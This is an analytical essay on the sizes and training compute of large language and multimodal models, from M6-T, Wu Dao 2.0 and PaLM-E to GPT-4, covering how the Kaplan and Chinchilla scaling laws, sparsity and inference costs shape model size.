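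M6-T is the best case for working out what a trillion parameters meant in training compute, because Yang and colleagues gave all the dimensions. Each expert consists of two tables of numbers, 1,024 by 21,248, which makes 43.5 million parameters. There are 960 experts in each of 24 layers:

43.5 million × 960 × 24 ≈ 1.003 trillion

The attention parameters, which every token uses, add only 0.1 billion. If a token passes through one expert per layer, it uses only about 1.15 billion of the model's parameters, with 24 × 43.5 million in the experts and 0.1 billion in attention.

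The amount of data was small too. Each of 480 chips processed 8 examples at a time, and an example had at most 16 image patches and 128 words, or 144 tokens. Training stopped after 30,000 steps, because Alibaba was short of computing resources and the hardware was unstable. That makes at most

480 × 8 × 144 × 30,000 ≈ 16.6 billion tokens

and the 6ND rule then gives

6 × 1.15 billion × 16.6 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

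GPT-3 had about a sixth of M6-T's parameters but took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 2,800 times as much as M6-T. Using M6-T's total parameter count in the formula instead of its active count gives 10²³ FLOP, which is almost 900 times too high and would wrongly put its training compute on GPT-3's scale.

The estimate could be somewhat low. Alibaba gave each expert room for a quarter more tokens than it needed on average, and the chips also did arithmetic on the empty places. The finished model used several routers at once, but a limit on the number of tokens per expert kept the arithmetic close to that of a single router. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, GPT-3 would have used hundreds of times as much compute. The 960 experts shared 16.6 billion tokens, so each processed about 17 million on average, fewer than its number of parameters.

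The idle parameters did help, however. Yang and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with 100 billion, 250 billion and 1 trillion parameters that needed about the same arithmetic per token, and the larger ones predicted better. A total parameter count measures how much a model can store, but it is a poor guide to what the model cost and to how it would compare with a dense model of the same size.

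### Wu Dao 2.0 and the 10-trillion-parameter M6

The press treated Wu Dao 2.0 as a record. Zeta Alpha (2021), a company that makes a search tool for research papers, introduced it as ten times larger than GPT-3 in an interview with Jie Tang and Jiaao He. The training software, FastMoE, was a large part of the achievement. Jiaao He, a doctoral student, wrote most of it, and it ran on ordinary GPUs. Tang said the only earlier system that could train mixtures of experts at this scale depended on Google's own chips and programs.

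Jiaao He said that the general ability of mixtures of experts was still unclear, and Tang said that adding parameters this way did not guarantee better performance.

Tsinghua KEG, Tang's research group, later said it had built the model by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts, for a total of 1.75 trillion. If the shared parts and one expert together are the size of the original dense model, each expert has about 3.6 billion parameters. Each token would then use about 4.8 billion parameters with one expert or about 8.4 billion with two, less than half a percent of the model in either case.

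The group's next large model was GLM-130B, a dense, text-only model. It has less than a thirteenth of Wu Dao 2.0's parameters but uses 15 to 27 times as many on each token. When Tsinghua KEG described its plans to extend GLM-130B to trillions of parameters by adding experts, it acknowledged that mixture-of-experts models do not perform as well as dense models of the same scale. This is strong evidence against ranking the two kinds of model on one list, because the group had itself built what was recently the largest model in the world.

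The 10-trillion-parameter M6 went further in the same direction. Alibaba's announcement, as Verdict reported it, presented the model as the largest pre-trained AI model in the world, well beyond the trillion-parameter models of Google and Microsoft. It has 48 layers with 10,240 experts each. An expert has 20.4 million parameters, so together they hold

20.4 million × 10,240 × 48 ≈ 10 trillion

At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill 20,000 gigabytes, more than the memory of the 512 GPUs that Alibaba used. Lin, Yang and their colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared one set of parameters, so the GPUs had to hold only about 210 billion of them. In the second, they copied that set into every layer and trained the copies separately, keeping part of the model in the servers' slower CPU memory.

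A training step took about 14 seconds in the first stage, when the layers shared parameters, and about 180 seconds in the second, when each had its own. The whole run lasted around 10 days and 15,000 steps. If training steps filled all of that time, about 11,000 of them were in the first stage, and the model had 10 trillion separate parameters for only about 4,000.

M6-10T's active parameter count is harder to determine than M6-T's. Its experts form 80 groups, and a router in each group picks one expert, so a token could use up to 80 experts per layer, or 79 billion parameters in all. If Alibaba limited the number of tokens each expert could process as tightly as it had in M6-T, the effective number of active parameters would be little more than 1 billion.

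The hardware limits how much compute the training could have used. Running 512 V100 chips for 10 days comes to 14 GPU-years, and the actual total was lower because the first stage used only half the chips. Lin and colleagues put GPT-3's training at around 300 GPU-years. At the V100's peak speed, 14 GPU-years is at most 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total.

The M6-10T paper also left open whether the model was good at practical tasks. It showed that the model predicted text better than M6-T after training on the same number of examples, and called the work an initial step towards understanding such large models. M6-10T is best seen as a demonstration that engineers could train a model with 10 trillion parameters on a modest cluster.

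According to The Decoder, another Chinese team used a Sunway supercomputer to train a mixture-of-experts model with 1.93 trillion parameters in a first test, and showed that its software could also handle models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion. The largest of these exceeds the 100 trillion parameters rumoured for GPT-4, but the team showed only that the machine could hold and run a model of that size, and no one finished training one.

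### PaLM-E

PaLM-E came closest to the half-trillion-parameter multimodal transformer that Kokotajlo had imagined for 2023. No multimodal model with a published size used more parameters on each token. M6-10T had eighteen times as many parameters in total, so by that measure Driess and colleagues were wrong to believe that PaLM-E was the largest vision-language model reported.

Google built PaLM-E from two already trained networks. These were PaLM, a dense language model with 540 billion parameters trained on text, and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters trained to classify images. A small connecting layer passes the vision transformer's output to PaLM. Tokens representing a picture can go anywhere among the words of a sentence, so a user can insert two pictures into a question and ask what happened between them. PaLM then processes the words and pictures together and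 produces text.

That text can also be a plan for a robot. When asked to clean up a spilled drink, PaLM-E writes a first step, such as finding a sponge, and a separate control program moves the robot. The model then receives a new camera image and writes the next step.

About 96 percent of the parameters therefore came from a model that had learned from text alone, and only the small connecting layer was new. The combined model then received further training on a mixture of data, more than half of which came from one large collection of web images with text. Another 8.9 percent came from robots, and only half a percent was plain text, from Wikipedia.

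The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a robot benefits from a model that has also learned from ordinary pictures and text. In one test, the model had to plan how to grasp and stack blocks, with only 320 training examples for each task. A 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E trained only on data from that robot environment succeeded in 31 percent of grasping tasks and 33 percent of stacking tasks. When it was also trained on the full data mixture, which included ordinary pictures and text, it succeeded in 74 and 75 percent.

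This is a large effect, but a different image encoder also produced it. A version of the model whose encoder represents a scene as a set of objects in three dimensions reached 83 and 76 percent without any large-scale image data. In a kitchen environment, the full mixture raised the model's score for judging whether an action was possible from 0.78 to 0.87 (where 1 is perfect), but its score for noticing that an action had failed stayed at 0.91.

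The comparisons used versions with 12 billion and 84 billion parameters, so these results don't show that robots need half a trillion. In a third set of tasks, which involved pushing coloured blocks around a table, the 84-billion-parameter version beat the smaller one on two of the three.

The full-size PaLM-E showed its advantage mainly on questions about images. On OK-VQA, a test whose questions require outside knowledge, it scored 66.1, compared with 55.5 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The larger model's score was the best reported at the time, above the 64.5 of a PaLI model that Google had fine-tuned for the test. On two other benchmarks, for general questions about images and for caption writing, fine-tuned PaLI scored higher with one thirty-third as many parameters. This fits PaLM-E's design, since a huge text model adds a great deal of knowledge but does not by itself improve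 image recognition.

The clearest effect of size was that larger versions of PaLM-E forgot less. Training a network on something new changes its parameters, which can damage abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Driess and colleagues compared each PaLM-E with the PaLM model it was built from on 21 language benchmarks. On the tasks that involve writing text, the 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3 percent of its original performance, while the 562-billion-parameter version lost 3.9 percent.

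The training mixture contained so little plain text that the smaller model got little training in the language abilities it was losing. The experiment does not show why the larger model kept its abilities, and it covers only three sizes. A developer can also avoid the problem by freezing the language model, which means leaving its parameters unchanged and training only the parts that feed images into it. However, the frozen 12-billion-parameter version scored only 70.3 on general questions about images, compared with 76.2 for the version in which all parameters could change.

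The result was a reason to start with a large language model when building a multimodal one, and by then several existed. Text-only models had reached half a trillion parameters well before PaLM-E, with Megatron-Turing NLG at 530 billion in October 2021 and PaLM at 540 billion in April 2022. Because Google already had PaLM, it could build a multimodal model of that size without paying to train a new language model.

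### How large was GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as PaLM-E. Its technical report described a transformer that accepts images and text and produces text, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, citing competition and safety. It has never published it, so the usual estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters depends on leaks.

George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, made the first detailed claim about GPT-4's size in June 2023. He said on the podcast *Latent Space* that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a leading developer of the programming framework PyTorch at Meta, responded that he might have heard the same. Neither man worked at OpenAI or named a source.

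Three weeks later the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much fuller description. It put the model at about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and another 55 billion that all tokens share. The router picks two experts for each token. These numbers are at least consistent with one another:

total: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.83 trillion

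active: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 280 billion

The totals in the two accounts are within about 4 percent of each other, but one account has eight experts and the other sixteen. People with partial knowledge of the same model might well disagree in this way, but so might people who had heard the same rumour and filled in the details differently. SemiAnalysis published second, so its total is not clearly independent of Hotz's.

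Later statements have added only limited evidence. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a keynote speech that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so Huang was in a position to know, but he may have been repeating a figure already common in the industry. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, stated the 1.8 trillion figure as fact without citing a source.

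Erdil's own inferences, which he drew from OpenAI's prices and the speed of its models, were about models other than GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4o, a successor released in 2024, was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. This calculation assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, so it cannot confirm that figure. If the figure is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o is wrong by the same factor.

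The total is still most likely near 1.8 trillion parameters. Two early accounts gave that figure, nobody with direct knowledge has publicly offered a different one, and Huang had little reason to repeat a number he knew was badly wrong. The active count is much less certain because it comes from SemiAnalysis alone and depends on the details the accounts disagree on.

How fast models appear to have grown depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. GPT-4 had ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but only 1.6 times as many active ones, and it did about half as much arithmetic per token as PaLM-E. Yet if the leaked count is right, it used about 240 times as many parameters per token as M6-T, which had more than half as many in total. GPT-4 was a mixture of experts on the scale of the Chinese models, but its developer could afford to make each expert nearly as large as a whole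 earlier language model.

SemiAnalysis is also the main source on how GPT-4 learned to process images. By its account, OpenAI first trained the model on text alone, then added a separate vision encoder and trained the combination on about 2 trillion further tokens. The design reportedly resembled Flamingo's, in which extra attention layers inside the language model draw on the encoder's output, whereas PaLM-E places images in the same sequence as the words. The encoder and these layers would add to the 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, though it would have been the normal way to build such a model at the time.

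If the account is correct, the two largest multimodal models outside China in early 2023 were both text models to which their developers had later added vision. In December 2023, Google said that Gemini Ultra had instead been trained on text, images, audio and video from the start. It did not publish the model's parameter count.

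## How large should a model be for a given amount of training compute?

A developer planning a large training run usually knows its compute budget C before it knows the size of the model. Under the rule C = 6ND, it can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Researchers choose between these options using scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs and extrapolated to large ones. In 2022 a new law replaced the one most developers had followed, and it cut the recommended number of parameters for the largest budgets by about a factor of ten.

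### The loss formula and its optimum

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. For each token in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and researchers average this over the text. A loss of 1.69 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 18 percent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

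L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by about 18 percent.

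To find the best split for a fixed budget, substitute D = C/6N:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first penalty falls and the second rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, one percent more parameters would help exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Combining this condition with ND = C/6 gives

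N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The optimal size therefore grows as a power of compute, and the exponent depends only on α and β. If the two are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and the best ratio between them is the same at every budget. If α is the smaller, the parameter penalty is the more stubborn one, and the model has to grow faster than its data.

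### Kaplan's answer and Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues had answered the same question in 2020 with a slightly different formula. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the token lookup table, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens including repeats. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that, for training compute C, the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this formula, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens.

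Developers built their models accordingly. Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG, which was larger still, was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about one token for every two parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the optimum in three ways:

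- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The optimal size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget the loss formed a valley, with one best size at the bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted the loss formula above to all the results, which gave 0.46.

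All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. The first two give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for models of around 100 billion parameters, and this ratio became the usual rule of thumb.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on less than a quarter of the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Some of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or from test questions appearing in its larger training set. But the gain was large and appeared across very different tests,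 and a smaller, more direct trial supported the same conclusion. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one of 4.7 billion, close to the best size according to Kaplan's law.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Part of the answer is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for runs of every length and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. This distorted the results most at small budgets, where short runs matter most. It made smaller models trained for longer look best at those budgets, so the optimal size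 appeared to rise too steeply as budgets grew.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the token lookup table out of the parameter count and studying mostly small models. The table holds most of a very small model's parameters. One of their smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in the table. In their 1.5-billion-parameter network, the table has only about 5 percent as many parameters as the layers. Between these two networks, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without the table but only about 230-fold with it. Leaving out the table therefore made the optimal size seem to grow faster than it did.

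Chinchilla's analysis had errors too. Its third method favoured smaller models than the other two, with a 90th-percentile range for the exponent only 0.001 wide. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rounding alone lowers the formula's optimum from about 310 billion parameters (α = 0.339, β = 0.285) to about 240 billion (α = 0.34, β = 0.28). The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods, so the replication strengthened the main result but discredited some of the published numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviewed these and other criticisms and also found that the guidance held up.

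In the original paper, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the optimal model size grew more slowly at their larger compute budgets than at their smaller ones. A straight-line extrapolation may therefore still overestimate the optimal size.

### The same 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spent two ways

Kokotajlo's figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 159 times GPT-3's compute, is a convenient budget for comparing the laws. Scaling GPT-3 up by Kaplan's exponent gives

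175 billion × 159^0.73 ≈ 7.1 trillion parameters

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and

N = √(5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 650 billion parameters

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 scaled up by Kaplan's exponent, 0.73 | 7.1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.17 |
| GPT-3 scaled up by an exponent of 0.5 | 2.2 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 1.7 |
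| 20 tokens per parameter | 650 billion | 13 trillion | 20 |
| Chinchilla, first method | 630 billion | 13 trillion | 21 |
| Chinchilla, second method | 570 billion | 15 trillion | 26 |
| Chinchilla, third method, uncorrected | 330 billion | 25 trillion | 77 |

(The Chinchilla rows interpolate between sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues tabulated.)

The elevenfold gap between 7.1 trillion and 650 billion parameters has two causes of about equal weight. Replacing the exponent 0.73 with 0.5 shrinks the model by a factor of 3.2. The other factor of 3.4 comes from starting from GPT-3, which was too large for its compute. Under the 20-token rule, it should have had only 51 billion parameters.

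A developer who built the 7.1-trillion-parameter model would waste most of the money. By Chinchilla's published constants, it would reach a loss of about 1.88, against 1.82 for the 650-billion-parameter model. That difference represents a lot of compute, since a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could reach 1.88 with about a fourteenth as much. The uncorrected constants exaggerate the value of data, so the larger model would probably use less than 14 times the compute needed, though still several times as much.

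Someone who had predicted the compute exactly could have missed the parameter count by a factor of eleven, because Hoffmann and colleagues changed the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens, but not budgets or chip prices. Lohn and Musser, for example, imagined a GPT-4 with 17.5 trillion parameters, trained with 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute suits a model with 570 billion parameters, one-thirtieth of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues thought a dense model with a trillion parameters was unlikely to be the best choice for any budget below about 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that 10 trillion parameters would suit a budget of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

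Kaplan and colleagues warned against such long extrapolations of their law, because it would eventually predict a lower loss than so little data could support. They expected it to fail at or before roughly a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The central compute estimate is less than three times what GPT-3 used.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens, because a smaller model costs less to run.

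### Do images, audio and video change the answer?

The laws above describe text models. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. In all four cases the loss fell smoothly with size and compute, as a power law plus a constant, so the general shape of the formula carries over to other kinds of data. But this work came from the same group as Kaplan's law and predates Chinchilla, so it is a poor guide to the best split between parameters and tokens.

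When one model is trained on several kinds of data, they may compete for its parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) covers text, speech, images and code, alone and in combination. Its formula adds a term for the interaction between two kinds of data, which can raise the loss (competition) or lower it (synergy). The paper used this formula to predict the scale at which speech and text would stop competing, and confirmed the prediction by training a model with 30 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that run took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If other pairs behave similarly, competition is mainly a problem for small models, and the largest multimodal transformers are well beyond the scale at which it occurs.

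Shukor and colleagues studied how best to split training compute between model size and data for models trained on text and images from the start. Their main experiments used models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. For dense models with a single network, the optimal size grew as C^0.53 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.47, where C is training compute. These exponents are close to Chinchilla's. Their formula predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, which they had left out of the fit, to within about half a percent on average.

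For models that join an image encoder to a language model, Shukor and colleagues found a size exponent of 0.64. That figure is less reliable, since the exponents for size and tokens should add up to about 1 but here add up to 1.10, perhaps because the encoder's compute counts separately. When they refitted their law to random resamples of the data, the size exponent averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The range within one standard deviation of that average includes Chinchilla's value and nearly reaches 0.64.

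The exponent also depended on the mix of data. It rose from 0.53 to 0.58 when the share of captioned images, which contain more image tokens than text tokens, fell from 45 to 20 percent, so a larger share of images favoured more tokens over more parameters. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) similarly found, in models that both interpret and generate images, that vision needs much more data than language does.

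Two teams at Tencent published studies in 2026 that are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters. On text, the optimal compute per token (which is nearly proportional to active parameters) grew with an exponent of about 0.42, with or without an image encoder. On multimodal data, the exponent was 0.46 with a pretrained encoder and 0.57 without one. They attribute the difference to the larger network needed to learn vision from raw pixels.

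In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained similar models without an encoder, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Their text exponent was about 0.65, and their multimodal exponent fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as they raised the ratio of multimodal to text tokens from 0.1 to 0.3. The fall fits Shukor's result on data mixes, but the exponents are far above Chen's and closer to Kaplan's. The high values may be partly due to method, since Wu and colleagues left the lookup table out of their parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and took losses partway through their runs. They got similar exponents with a second method, but it used the same runs, so it is not independent confirmation.

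In one set of measurements, a model trained on three multimodal tokens for every ten text tokens needed about 17 percent more total compute to reach the same text loss as a text-only model. With one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, it needed about 5 percent more. At these proportions, adding images has little effect on what a given amount of compute can achieve.

The training method can matter more than the data. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models of text, images and audio that learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Such a model with 3 billion parameters needs at least 480 billion tokens, or 160 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The best ratio falls slowly as the number of parameters, N, grows, in proportion to N^−0.16. If that trend continued up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the optimal model would have about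 330 billion parameters and 75 tokens per parameter, making it half the size that Chinchilla's ratio gives.

### What sparsity changes

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the question further, because only their active parameters count towards training compute. Researchers describe such a model by its sparsity, which *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) defines as the share of experts that a token does not use. Chen's models activate 8 of 256 experts, a sparsity of 97 percent.

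Sparsity shifts the optimum because it shrinks the parameter penalty in the loss formula. Suppose that a model has s times as many total parameters as active ones, and that idle parameters help as much as active ones. The penalty becomes A/(sN)^α, where N is now the number of active parameters, while compute is still 6ND. Since the penalty is smaller for the same compute, the next unit of compute reduces the loss more if it is used to train on more tokens. With α = β, the optimal number of active parameters falls by a factor of √s, the total number of parameters and the number of tokens both rise by √s, and the ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by a factor of s.

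For s = 8 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 650-billion-parameter dense model would become a model with 1.8 trillion total and 230 billion active parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. This overstates the effect, since an idle parameter is worth less than an active one, but experiments have found changes in the same direction. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, adding experts at a fixed budget lowers the optimal number of active parameters and raises the optimal number of tokens. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), greater sparsity raised the optimal total parameter count, lowered the optimal active count and reduced the loss at all five budgets tested.

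Total and active parameter counts can therefore move in opposite directions for the same training compute. A forecaster who expected dense models could predict the compute exactly and still forecast too few total parameters and too many active ones.

It is less clear whether the best ratio of tokens to active parameters keeps rising with scale. For their sparse multimodal models, Shukor and colleagues found that the optimal number of active parameters grew as C^0.36 and the number of tokens as C^0.66, so the ratio would double with every tenfold increase in compute. *NaViL* (2025), a later study of native multimodal models, describes this as an unbalanced scaling law in which tokens matter more than active parameters. But Shukor and colleagues tried only models with eight experts and one active per token, and the exponents that Wu and colleagues found for sparse models suggest that the ratio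 falls with scale. Shukor and colleagues also found that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones with the same active parameter count shrank as the models grew.

### How far the fits are from the largest models

All these laws are based on training runs thousands of times smaller than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives each study's exponent for the growth of optimal model size with training compute. For Kaplan, Shukor and Wu, the compute of the largest run is an estimate from the reported model sizes and token counts.

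| Study | Kind of model | Active parameters | Size exponent | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Distance to 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Text, dense | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.73 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 42,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text, dense | 70 million to 16 billion | 0.46 to 0.50 | 3 × 10²¹ (second method) | 17,000 times |
| Shukor and colleagues | Text and images, dense | 0.3 to 4 billion | 0.53 to 0.64 | about 10²² | 5,000 times |
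| Shukor and colleagues | Text and images, sparse | 0.3 to 3.4 billion | 0.36 | about 10²² | 4,000 times |
| Chen and colleagues | Text and images, sparse | 71 million to 2.4 billion | 0.42 to 0.57 | below 6 × 10²¹ | over 8,000 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Text and images, sparse | 71 million to 3 billion | 0.62 to 0.69 | 6 × 10²¹ | 8,500 times |

Extrapolating this far turns small errors in an exponent into large errors in model size. Two laws that agree at 10²² FLOP but differ by 0.1 in their exponents recommend sizes 2.3 times apart at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two Tencent teams found text exponents that differ by more than 0.2, which over the same range becomes a factor of more than six in size.

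The gap is smaller for dense text models, because training Chinchilla tested the law at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, within a factor of 85 of that budget. None of the multimodal laws has a published test that close. Chen and colleagues expect models without an encoder to catch up with those that have one at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just beyond the range they measured. They estimate that training Kimi K2.5 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a thousand times as much.

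## Why did the largest models shrink after 2023 and grow again by 2026?

According to the scaling laws, a developer with more training compute should build a larger model. Training budgets kept rising after GPT-4, but the models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling in late 2024 were probably much smaller than GPT-4. By 2026 the largest models with published sizes had passed GPT-4's leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters, though most used far fewer parameters on each token.

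The evidence that the largest models shrank is indirect. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that OpenAI has published no parameter counts for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or their successors.

### Estimating an undisclosed size

A customer can still measure how fast a model writes and look up what it costs. Both depend on size, because every time chips produce a token they have to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations for each active one. In December 2024 Erdil used speed and price to estimate the sizes of two models:

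| Model | Output speed (tokens a second) | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimate) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimate) |

Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size with Epoch AI's model of serving costs. It calculates what a token costs at different speeds for GPT-4 and for scaled-down copies of it, assuming they run on Nvidia H200 chips that could otherwise earn $3 an hour each. A copy about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, would generate well over 100 tokens a second and leave OpenAI a plausible profit at $10 per million tokens. Erdil thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

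Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was harder to estimate, because a very well optimised system might serve GPT-4 itself at Sonnet's speed and price and just break even. But Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, and he noticed that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. He called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess.

Open models provided separate evidence that a smaller model could perform as well as GPT-4. Two dense models, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, scored above the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

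Speed and price are better evidence of a model's active parameters, those it uses on each token, than of its total, which weakens Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's total size. Erdil compared GPT-4o with scaled-down versions of GPT-4, which by the leaked figures uses about 15 percent of its parameters on each token. Later the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent. An eighth of GPT-4's active count is 35 billion, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's. If OpenAI had built GPT-4o like DeepSeek-V3, the model could have had three times the total Erdil estimated and still needed about the same arithmetic per token. It would have needed more memory, but a developer can spread a model over more chips.

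Speed also depends on how a developer runs a model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro in two versions, one two to three times as fast as the other, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. If both have the same parameters, as the names suggest, an outsider who timed only the fast one would have underestimated the model's size.

Prices reflect the market as well as costs. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in 2026 it cost $15 per million output tokens and produced about 33 tokens a second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost the same in 2024, but Erdil guessed that it was a seventh of Kimi K3's size. Moonshot had better chips and a design with few active parameters, so a method of estimating size that is calibrated to one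 year's hardware does not work for the next year's. The same paper points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a cheap substitute for American ones.

It is still very likely that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI's price fell sixfold in 20 months while the speed more than doubled, and better chips alone would hardly explain both. The figure of 200 billion parameters is much less certain.

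### Why smaller models made sense

Erdil calculated that the largest models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters if the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued. He gave several reasons why developers made their models smaller instead.

The first reason the largest models shrank was demand. Until early 2023, developers aimed for compute-optimal models. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, far more people used these models than developers had expected, and inference became a large part of the cost. Developers could then save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. An overtrained model costs more to train, but less to run for each token it generates.

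The corrected fit to Chinchilla's data shows how large the savings can be. It predicts a loss of about

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

for a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 8 trillion in all. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 22 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and one with 150 billion needs about 42 trillion. Training takes 6ND operations, and serving takes about 2N for each token. The table gives the sum of the two, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP:

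| Tokens served over the model's life | 400 billion parameters | 200 billion parameters | 150 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 17 trillion | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 trillion | 9.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
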